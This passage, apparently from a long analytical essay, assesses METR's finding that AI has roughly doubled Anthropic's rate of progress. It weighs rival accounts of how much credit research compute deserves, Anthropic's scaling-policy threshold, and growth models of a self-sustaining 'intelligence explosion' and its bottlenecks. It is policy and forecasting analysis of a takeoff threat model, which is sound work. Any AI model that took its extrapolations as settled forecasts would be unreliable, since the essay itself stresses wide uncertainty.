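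Public models have also improved faster by METR's other main measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The original estimate, for models from 2019 to early 2025, was about seven months, so the doubling rate is 1.9 times as high. The close match with the estimate for Anthropic is partly a coincidence, because the older trend begins five years earlier and the new figure comes from harder tasks and several companies' models.

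Neither measure shows how much more useful the models have become in daily work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts index scores into time horizons and compares them with those from company records of real tasks. At an 80 per cent success rate, the converted horizon is 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

A constant gap would not affect the acceleration, since both measures would grow at the same rate. But Naam also finds that the horizon in OpenAI's records grew much more slowly between June and October than the conversion predicts. As with OpenAI's success rates, a shift to harder jobs may be hiding some of the improvement. Even so, the slower growth is a good reason not to take METR's result to mean that everything a model can do is improving twice as fast as before.

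### What else changed at Anthropic

A company can improve its models by using more compute to train them or by finding better methods, which make the same compute go further. Adding the two gives the overall rate:

$$
g_{\text{capability}}=g_{\text{training compute}}+g_{\text{software}}
$$

Each $g$ is a growth rate. Suppose training compute and software each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total has doubled to four units and training compute still contributes one, software must now contribute three. Software progress at Anthropic must therefore have sped up by more than the models' progress did, and Cotra estimates that it sped up by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.

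Several things could have caused that, and they all changed at about the same time. Anthropic hired many more people, ran more experiments, adopted new training methods and gave its researchers better agents. METR could not run a trial in which only one of these changed, so it had to judge from timing, internal data and what the staff told it.

The staff disagreed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to dprkay, a third favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

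In informal Slack polls, the average staff estimate was that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People voted with emoji reactions, and the polls were about personal speed rather than how fast the models improve.

Hiring can explain an acceleration only if hiring has sped up or become more effective. Anthropic's staff was already growing quickly before October 2025, so the earlier rate of progress already reflects that growth. A company may need to double its research staff every year just to keep progress at a constant rate, because the easiest improvements have been made. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities is growing 1.5- to 2-fold a year, but does not know whether this is faster than before.

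METR estimates that AI accounts for roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration, a subjective judgement that it says carries substantial uncertainty. If overall progress is twice as fast as before, the simplest interpretation is that it would be 1.2 times as fast without AI. Economists would more often divide the credit in proportion to logarithms, because the causes multiply. AI would then contribute a factor of $2^{0.8}$, or 1.74, and everything else a factor of 1.15.

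### Does research compute deserve some of the credit?

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that 80 per cent is too high. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but most research compute goes to experiments. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. Some of what looks like AI's contribution would then come from the extra experiments.

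Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute an exponent of 0.45. Suppose a company has a fixed number of researchers, $N$, and AI makes each of them $K$ times as productive. Each unit of research is worth $v$ to the company, and each unit of compute, $C$, costs $r$. It then chooses $C$ to make

$$
v\,(KN)^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}-rC
$$

as large as possible. The best choice is

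$$
C=KN\left(\frac{0.45\,v}{r}\right)^{1/0.55}
$$

so if researchers become twice as productive, the company should use twice as much compute. The table shows how fast research then goes, compared with its original speed.

| | Original compute | Twice the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 | 1.37 |
| With AI that doubles productivity | 1.46 | 2 |

On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55 per cent of the doubling and compute for 45 per cent. If the two together explain METR's 80 per cent, AI accounts for 44 per cent of the whole acceleration, compute for 36 per cent, and other causes for the remaining 20 per cent.

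The calculation assumes that the company can enlarge its research budget. If the budget were fixed, Anthropic would buy no extra compute when its researchers became more productive, because a cost-minimising company under Cobb-Douglas spends a constant share on each input. The full 80 per cent would then be due to AI. But Anthropic's spending has grown enormously, so Tadepalli's assumption is more realistic.

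The split also depends on the exponents, which can be estimated from the capital share. If the labour exponent were near 0.9, AI would get almost all the credit, but an efficient company would then spend nine times as much on researchers as on compute. In practice, AI companies mostly spend more on compute. With Ho and Whitfill's central figure of 67 per cent for compute, AI would get only a third of the joint credit, or about 26 per cent of the whole acceleration.

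#### If extra compute gets more expensive

The weakest assumption is that a company can always buy more compute at the same price. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, describes how Tadepalli tested it. If each extra unit costs more than the last, the company buys less and AI deserves more of the credit. Let $m$ be the factor by which the cost of an extra unit rises each time the company doubles its compute. The formula then gives

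$$
\text{AI's share of the joint credit}=\frac{0.55+\log_2 m}{1+\log_2 m}
$$

| Rise in the cost of an extra unit, per doubling of compute | Growth in compute if AI makes researchers 4 times as productive | AI's share of the joint credit | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5 times | 2.0 times | 72% | 57% |
| 2 times | 1.6 times | 78% | 62% |
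| 2.5 times | 1.5 times | 81% | 64% |
| 4 times | 1.3 times | 85% | 68% |

Tadepalli emphasises that the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling for AI to get 80 per cent of the joint credit. That is a steep increase, but AI's share would still be 72 per cent if the cost rose by only 50 per cent with each doubling.

Anthropic paid a premium for $5.0bn of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, which is some evidence of rising costs. The premium shows that extra compute was not available at the usual price, but a single quarter's purchases can't show how fast the cost rises with each doubling.

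If labour and compute are complements, compute gets more of the credit again. Faster researchers produce a backlog of ideas that are worth little until tested, so the company keeps buying compute even at high prices. In Tadepalli's version with complements, AI's share of the joint credit stays below 75 per cent even if the cost rises fourfold with each doubling. Comments from Anthropic's staff give this some support. One researcher told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

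#### If the company adjusts slowly

Anthropic may have wanted more research compute but been unable to get it in time. Tadepalli calculates that AI would get 80 per cent of the joint credit only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. If it had made half the adjustment, AI's share would be 71 per cent. Tadepalli thinks such a slow response is implausible because AI companies constantly think about how to divide up their compute.

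OpenAI's experience in August suggests that companies can move compute between projects within days. After it restricted where staff could run Astra, about 85 per cent of the reinforcement-learning compute this freed went to other models. But those chips were already available for research. Tadepalli's argument requires total research compute to grow, which may mean taking chips from paying customers or obtaining more chips in a tight market. The reallocation is weaker evidence that companies can do this.

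Anthropic's accounts provide a rough check on whether its research compute grew enough to keep pace with any gain in researchers' productivity from AI. Research compute was already growing every year, by about threefold as Kwa estimates, and the earlier rate of progress relied on that growth. Only compute growth above that rate can therefore help to explain an acceleration. If AI doubled researchers' productivity over the past year, research compute would have had to grow about sixfold to keep pace.

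The growth was probably smaller in the first half of 2026. The earlier estimates imply that Anthropic's spending on research compute grew by a factor of 1.5 to 3.6 in a year. If each unit became 30 per cent cheaper, the quantity grew by a factor of about 2 to 5. In the third quarter, the company's total compute bill was 4.8 times as large as a year before. The quantity of research compute could therefore have grown sixfold, but only if research kept its share of the bill and the short-term premium was small. The accounts therefore fit a partial adjustment better than a full one, and with Greenblatt's exponents, AI's share of the acceleration would be somewhat above 44 per cent.

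#### Whether AI caused the extra compute

Even if Tadepalli is right about the quantities, METR could reply that AI made the extra compute worth buying. If agents had never improved, researchers would have had fewer ideas ready to test, and the company would have had no reason to double its experiments. In the example, removing AI would return research to its original speed once the company adjusted its spending, so by this reasoning the whole doubling is due to AI.

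Both ways of counting are legitimate, because they answer different questions. To estimate what would have happened without AI agents, one should credit the agents with the compute they made worthwhile. That compute should be counted separately when estimating the effect of a legal limit on research compute, since research in the example would then be 1.46 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Tadepalli addresses the second question and concludes that the result favours rules restricting research compute.

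However, some of the extra compute would have arrived anyway. Anthropic's revenue and access to investors' money grew very quickly, and it would have used some of that money to run more experiments even with the agents of 2025. That part of the increase should not be credited to AI researchers or counted in METR's 80 per cent, unless one also credits AI for the products that earned the money.

### Anthropic's own threshold

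These differences matter in practice because Anthropic has promised to watch for a doubling in the rate of progress. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about managing the risks of its models, has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

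Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The private version that METR read was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in it was just below 2. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and argued that describing the result as roughly 2 instead of less than 2 would have told the public more. All these estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter scientifically, but it can determine whether a fixed policy threshold is met.

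METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it said those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic uses as an early warning. METR's review of the February report had urged Anthropic to publish evidence that would serve as a leading indicator, rather than rely so heavily on a staff survey.

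Anthropic has since warned investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, because METR found that progress was about twice as fast and considered AI the main cause.

The policy's wording leaves room for disagreement. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained before AI was contributing much. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow for part of METR's baseline period, the policy's standard would give a lower acceleration. The policy also covers overall progress, while METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks.

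The answer also depends on how much of the doubling AI has to explain. If progress is exactly twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the change on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress 1.74 times as fast. With Tadepalli's 44 per cent, the factor is 1.36. Anthropic could therefore be right that its research is less than twice as fast as it would be without AI, even if its models are improving twice as fast as they used to. But as Cotra describes the policy, AI need only be a plausible cause of the doubling, and METR's central estimates would be enough to meet that standard.

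## What would turn AI's contribution into a feedback loop

Agents can double the speed of research without starting a feedback loop. Suppose a company's research effort has been growing threefold a year, and new agents double it overnight but never get any better. The rate of software progress doubles at first, but the company then uses up the easier improvements faster. Under the growth model that economists usually apply to research, the rate falls to 1.4 times its old level after six months and 1.2 times after a year. The company keeps its lead, but its rate of progress gradually returns to what it was.

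The gain compounds only if faster research produces agents that speed up research again. Cunningham and colleagues call the strong form of this a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even without more staff, training compute or other outside input. They avoid the more popular term, recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham explain that some writers apply the term to any feedback, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no people.

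Fully automating research would not guarantee such an acceleration. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that an explosion might not happen if good ideas became scarce quickly enough, or if research had to wait for something AI could not supply.

### Software that improves itself

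Eth and Davidson set out a simple model of the loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI can do every part of AI research and that the company never gets another chip.

Their example begins with one AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of AIs doubles each time while the number of papers needed triples.

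Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two AIs finish them in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. However many doublings there are, their total time never exceeds eight months. Taken literally, this means infinite progress in eight months, so the model must stop applying at some point. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow progress eventually, but see no reason for those limits to lie just above human ability.

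They summarise the difference between the two cases in one number, $r$, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. (It has nothing to do with the price of compute, which had the same symbol in earlier formulas.) A new capability counts as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's intellectual output as twice the efficiency would. If $S$ is the level of software and $Q$ is cumulative research, then

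$$
S\propto Q^{\,r}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last one}}=\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}
$$

The numerator is how much more work the next doubling takes, and the denominator is 2 because there are twice as many AIs to do it. If $r$ is above one, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty and progress accelerates. The slowing example has an $r$ of about 0.6 and the accelerating one about 1.7. In the growth model this comes from, $r$ equals $\lambda/(1-\phi)$, so it already accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

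Progress could be fast for a while even with a low $r$. If software initially doubled in a month and $r$ were 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If $r$ were 3, those four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

The size of the initial workforce is uncertain too. Eth and Davidson calculate that the chips used to train a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it once training ended. But if an AI needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, even ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

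### How large r is

Researchers can estimate $r$ from the past, when people did all the work, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson mostly rely on estimates from Epoch:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
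| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image-recognition estimate is the most relevant, but its range of 0.8 to 2.4 includes both outcomes. The last row is Eth and Davidson's own rough calculation. The typical algorithm improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer-science graduates grew by about 7 per cent. Most programmers do not invent algorithms, so this is very weak evidence.

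These estimates mostly measure the efficiency of training or of a single algorithm. They leave out better ways to use a finished model, and they miss most new capabilities. Eth and Davidson think accounting for each omission could raise $r$ by up to a factor of two, and their best guess for $r$ is 1 to 4.

They then reduce it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while researchers had more compute every year. Some methods only work, or only become worth inventing, at a scale nobody has tried before. Researchers could have been picking the easiest improvements at each new scale, and with fixed hardware there would be no new scales. This adjustment is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it moves the middle of the range close to the point where progress neither speeds up nor slows down.

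### What experiments do to the loop

The effect of experiment compute can be made explicit with the Cobb-Douglas formula. Let $K$ be a fixed amount of experiment compute and $N$ the quantity of AI labour, which doubles whenever software does. Research input is then

$$
R=K^{\alpha}N^{1-\alpha}
$$

A doubling of software now multiplies research input by only $2^{1-\alpha}$, because the company has twice the AI labour but no more experiments. The next doubling still takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work. Progress accelerates only if

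$$
(1-\alpha)\,r>1
$$

With Greenblatt's value of 0.45 for $\alpha$, $r$ must exceed about 1.8 for the loop to accelerate. At the image-recognition estimate of 1.4, each doubling would take 18 per cent less time than the last without experiments, but 12 per cent more with them. If the first doubling took 30 days, the next three would then take 34, 38 and 42. If $r$ were 3, they would take 26, 22 and 19 days, so the loop would accelerate even with experiments.

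The next table repeats the calculation for the other values of $\alpha$ implied by the estimates of labour's elasticity. A figure above one in the last two columns means progress slows.

| Exponent on experiment compute, α | r needed for acceleration | Length of each doubling relative to the last, r = 1.4 | The same, r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 0.45 | 1.8 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
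| 0.67 | 3.0 | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| 0.81 | 5.3 | 1.44 | 1.10 |

Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2 already includes a deduction for fixed compute, so it should be compared with 1. Comparing it with 1.8 would count the shortage of experiments twice. Their range of 1 to 4 does not include this deduction, but the estimates behind it count only researchers as input. If compute per researcher was also growing, research input grew faster than the headcount and the true $r$ is lower than estimated. At the growth rates that Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, and with $\alpha$ at 0.45, an $r$ of 1.4 measured by headcount would correspond to a true $r$ of about 1.1.

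#### If labour cannot replace experiments

The loop fails if compute and labour are strict complements, meaning that each experiment needs a fixed amount of both. Once there are enough AIs to run every experiment the chips allow, more AIs add nothing. Research input then stays constant while improvements get harder to find, so no value of $r$ produces an acceleration. Even with $r$ at 3, each doubling takes 26 per cent longer than the last.

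Between these extremes, an acceleration could begin and then stop. When the elasticity of substitution is below one, each successive 1% increase in AI labour adds a smaller percentage to research output. Suppose $r$ is 3 and AI labour starts with an elasticity of 0.55. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the acceleration ends once the company has 2.4 times as much AI labour as it started with. If it is 0.83, the lower end of Davidson's guess, the acceleration lasts until AI labour has grown about eightyfold. Whitfill and Wu found evidence for both strong substitution and almost none, so either outcome is possible.

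Eth and Davidson's main reply is that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If every doubling of software halved that compute, the supply of experiments would grow as fast as AI labour, and the threshold for $r$ would return to 1. If it reduced the compute by about 30 per cent, the threshold would be 1.3. This reply works for tests of a fixed size, but not for tests that are informative only when the model is nearly as large as the next one the company will release, because the company can use the same efficiency gain to make that next model more capable.

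Companies may also need fewer large tests than they run now. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. A huge AI workforce could look for bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear and study each result more thoroughly. It could also concentrate on work that needs little compute, such as better instructions and tools for existing models. These would all weaken the limit, though nobody has shown they would remove it.

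#### What the two shares reveal

Two companies could each have automated all their research and have a capital share of 100 per cent, yet be in very different positions. If the first spends 80 per cent of its budget on experiments and 20 per cent on agents, and has divided the money well, its software loop accelerates only if $r$ is above 5. If the second has the opposite split, an $r$ above 1.25 is enough. A large share for experiment compute weakens a loop that runs on software alone, and a large share for AI labour strengthens it. In a well-divided budget, the assistance share is the exponent on AI labour, so the condition becomes

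$$
\text{assistance share}\times r>1
$$

This also holds while people do part of the work, provided their number stays the same. OpenAI's assistance share in mid-August was plausibly between 3 and 14 per cent. Sustaining an acceleration would require an $r$ of about 33 at the lower share and 7 at the higher. The highest estimate for November, about a third, would require an $r$ of 3. Agents that only became cheaper and more numerous could not have sustained an acceleration in August on any reasonable estimate of $r$.

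But better agents also take over kinds of work that agents could not do before. This raises the assistance share, an effect the formula leaves out. In Tadepalli's model, doing more kinds of tasks had a far greater effect on research than having more agents. A company could therefore be well short of the condition and still approach it quickly.

### How long each round takes

In the simple model, each improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, a company has to find the improvement, train a new AI model with it, then test and deploy that model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), another Forethought paper, calls the length of this cycle the generation time. It shows that progress cannot become infinite at a definite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in this way, a possibility the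 paper describes as neglected.

The eight-month example shows how much this matters. Suppose each doubling requires a new generation of AI, and no generation can take less than a month. The first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, as before, but every later one takes a full month. After eight months the company has completed six doublings, a 64-fold improvement, but software keeps doubling once a month instead of speeding up further.

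Training the largest models can take several months, so the cycle has been long. Eth and Davidson answer that companies could choose shorter training runs. If better methods made training 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. It would have a strong reason to do so if a model might be out of date within weeks. Improving the tools around a model requires no training run. Long training runs are therefore more likely to delay an acceleration than to prevent one, unless the gains from everything else prove small.

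### Better models can pay for more compute

A company that improves its models can sell more, buy more compute with the revenue and use that compute to improve the models again. Todd describes this as a flywheel, and it is already happening. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also treats the software loop as only one of several in AI development.

The earlier formula can include this loop. Suppose AI does all the research, and the company divides any new compute between experiments and agents in the old proportions. Let $\psi$ be the number of times compute doubles for each doubling of software. Progress then accelerates if

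$$
(1-\alpha+\psi)\,r>1
$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.45 and $r$ at 1.4, the software loop alone slows down. More revenue can reverse this by paying for more compute. The reversal requires a $\psi$ of only about 0.16, which means 12 per cent more compute for each doubling of software. If experiments and labour are strict complements, compute has to grow by 64 per cent with each doubling.

A high capital share helps here even before agents do much research. Money can eventually buy chips in almost any quantity, but the supply of good researchers grows slowly. Suppose the number of researchers is fixed and $r$ is 1.4. To keep progress from slowing, compute of all kinds must roughly double with each doubling of software if its output elasticity is 0.7, and grow about 3.5-fold if the elasticity is 0.4. Besiroglu and colleagues made the same argument about the whole economy, in which growth pays for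 the capital that produces more ideas.

This loop is slower because winning customers, signing contracts and building data centres takes time. Its strength is also hard to measure. Anthropic's compute costs rose 3.8-fold in a year, but investors paid for some of that, much of the capacity served customers, and the company would have gained customers even if its models had improved less. Todd adds that competition from open models can keep prices well below what AI is worth to its users, so a more useful model may not bring in proportionally more money.

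Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing about tenfold a year once it accounts for most of the industry's revenue. If its revenue grew tenfold a year for two more years from its rate in the first half of 2026, it would reach $3.3tn a year, about a tenth of US output. Cunningham and colleagues expect shortages of power and capital, or the growth of the economy as a whole, to limit compute eventually.

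Better chips could postpone that limit. According to Eth and Davidson, each time cumulative research on computer hardware doubled, the cost of computing halved about seven times. For AI chips between 2006 and 2022, it halved about five times per doubling. They warn that both figures may be too high. If AI speeds up chip design, the returns could be large, but the factories would still have to be built.

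### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra starts from an estimate that software progress there has sped up by a factor of about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and how much of it AI caused are both uncertain.

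Labour is only one input to software progress. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, making software progress 2 to 3 times faster requires labour productivity to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the productivity uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra suggests it may be around 10 times after several months.

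Cotra emphasises that this would require everything a researcher does to go ten times as fast, which is different from giving every researcher nine assistants. In April, Redwood Research thought even a fourfold gain of this kind at Anthropic was very unlikely.

Each step increases the uncertainty from the previous one. The next table uses METR's central estimate and the two values METR said would not surprise it. It assumes that compute and software previously contributed equally to progress, and it omits the last step, which accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

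| Overall acceleration | Acceleration of software | Uplift if labour's elasticity is 0.5 | Uplift if it is 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 130 |

The range is too wide to support any particular figure, but Cotra is right that the less labour matters to research, the more productive researchers must have become to explain a given acceleration.

The squaring also assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than before. If AI led Anthropic to buy more of it, as Tadepalli argues, labour productivity needs to rise less. In Tadepalli's simplest case, where compute grows as fast as productivity, a two- to threefold increase in software progress requires only a two- to threefold rise in labour productivity.

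The last step can be tested with the growth model. If research effort would normally grow threefold a year, and software progress runs at $a$ times its normal rate for $t$ years, effort has to reach

$$
a\times 3^{(a-1)t}
$$

times its normal level. With $a$ at 2, five months of faster progress requires 3.2 times the normal effort. Squaring that gives an uplift of 10, Cotra's figure. But with $a$ at 2.5 for a full year, effort would have to be 13 times its normal level and the uplift about 170. Nobody reports anything close to that. AI labour alone is therefore unlikely to have driven a full year of doubled progress. Either the effect of AI became large only in the last few months, or extra compute, hiring and new training methods did much of the work. METR's view that other causes played a large part in late 2025 fits this well.

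Cotra draws some support from informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as fast. But if they were thinking of how long their current work would take without AI, the real uplift is much lower. A researcher who used to spend half the week on code could correctly answer 12 if AI made coding 23 times as fast, but the value of the work would have risen only 4.8-fold. An uplift of about 5 would still be well above the 1.5 to 3 suggested by evidence from earlier in the year, and it could be right for a newer internal model. With equal elasticities and no extra compute, that uplift would make software progress 2.2 times as fast.

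### Would it lead to superintelligence within a year?

Cotra's essay has the subtitle "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The reasoning is that better AI will speed up researchers more, so the next improvements will arrive sooner. This conclusion depends on the acceleration compounding, and Cotra calls the extrapolation naive.

The result depends almost entirely on how soon the pace doubles again. Progress now runs at about twice its old rate, so what used to take a year takes six months. If the pace doubled after every such year's worth of progress, the next year's worth would take three months and the one after that six weeks, and the total time would never exceed one year, however many followed. If the pace doubled only after every two years' worth, the total time would never exceed two years. If the pace stayed where it is, ten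 years' worth of progress would take five years.

METR's data can hardly distinguish these cases. Its main analysis fits one change of slope in October 2025 and a constant rate since then, which is evidence of faster progress but doesn't show how quickly the rate is rising. dprkay's tentative reading that the pace reached double only recently would be better evidence of compounding if it held up with more models.

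The extrapolation also goes from narrow abilities to broad ones. METR measured well-specified tasks, and Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities these tasks require from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI could become extremely good at shortening training runs without becoming equally good at running a company or a clinical trial. It could even improve at only some parts of AI research, and the other parts would then slow the loop.

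Other forecasts concern automation, which would have to come before any runaway growth. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's automation index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over. But the index rose quickly partly because much of the work was already one level below AI-led, and the final tasks may be further from being AI-led than that.

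### Why the loop may be too weak

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to compare the loop's strength with what it would need. They add up two effects of better algorithms on the search for further ones:

$$
\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1
$$

The first term is the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries, which is below one in every industry economists have studied closely. The second term, the loop through AI, is the effect of algorithms on AI capability, $C$, multiplied by the effect of capability on research. If the two terms sum to more than one, progress accelerates without outside help.

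From the available data, they calculate that a feedback loop would require each one-point rise on Epoch's capability index to raise productivity in AI research by at least 15 per cent. Using engineers' reports of their own productivity gains, they roughly estimate that the figure has been about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, and they add that it has been rising.

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, uses their model but is much more pessimistic, and concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. With the same 15 per cent threshold, that would put the current return at between 1.5 and 3 per cent per point. The difference is easier to judge over a whole year. Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 points a year on the company's version of the index. If its points are comparable to Epoch's, the estimates imply these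 gains in research productivity:

| Return per point | Gain from 29 points |
|---|---|
| 1.5%, the low end of Naam's range | 1.5 times |
| 3%, the high end of Naam's range | 2.4 times |
| 9%, Cunningham and colleagues' estimate | 12 times |
| 15%, the level needed | 58 times |

Naam's range is close to the uplift of 1.5 to 3 that code counts and surveys support, although those cover different periods and models. Even Cotra's tenfold uplift, if it had all arrived in the past year, would mean a return of about 8 per cent per point, so one can accept Cotra's figure and still conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself. Anthropic's progress has sped up, but its compute and staff were also growing quickly, and a self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without that growth.

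Naam argues that the loop is weak partly because of diminishing returns. Keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. This is a good reason not to assume that every productivity gain speeds up progress. But it doesn't rule out acceleration, because $r$ already accounts for diminishing returns, and the disagreement is about how large $r$ is. Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's later data on unreleased models show a faster trend, though still not a runaway one.

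Both camps use Ege Erdil's work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Erdil and others for the finding that software progress has not been self-sustaining when people do the research. They cite later work by Erdil and colleagues for a different difficulty, that a shortage of high-quality data could hold back AI capabilities. A million automated researchers would not help much if the next model needed records of skilled work that nobody had collected. However, Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress makes better use of existing data, so the need for new data might not grow as fast as capability.

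Human judgement could be an even tighter limit. If people still had to choose which problems to work on, and more experiments could not make up for a bad choice, the number of good choices would limit progress however many agents were available. In the tests of research taste, models are getting better at choosing experiments but are still weak when the goal is unclear. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. Anthropic's researchers, though, described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon do so.

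### No obvious bottleneck for the next year

METR looked for limits of this kind inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz reports that it saw no strong diminishing returns. This seriously challenges the sceptics, because METR had seen internal data that they had not. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

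Outsiders cannot check the finding, however, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks along with the forecasts. The finding also applies to a company that expects much more compute over the year. Researchers who can run several times as many experiments as last year may not notice a limit that would stop them if the supply of chips were fixed. METR's finding and Naam's estimate could therefore both be correct, and progress could keep accelerating through 2027 because revenue and investment keep funding the experiments that a purely software loop would lack.

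Whitfill and Cunningham reached a similar position in their METR note without access to Anthropic's internal data. They considered whether shortages of data, experiments, or compute for training and running models would end an acceleration early, and whether AI's new abilities might be too specialised to sustain it. They found none of the evidence overwhelming and concluded that they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.
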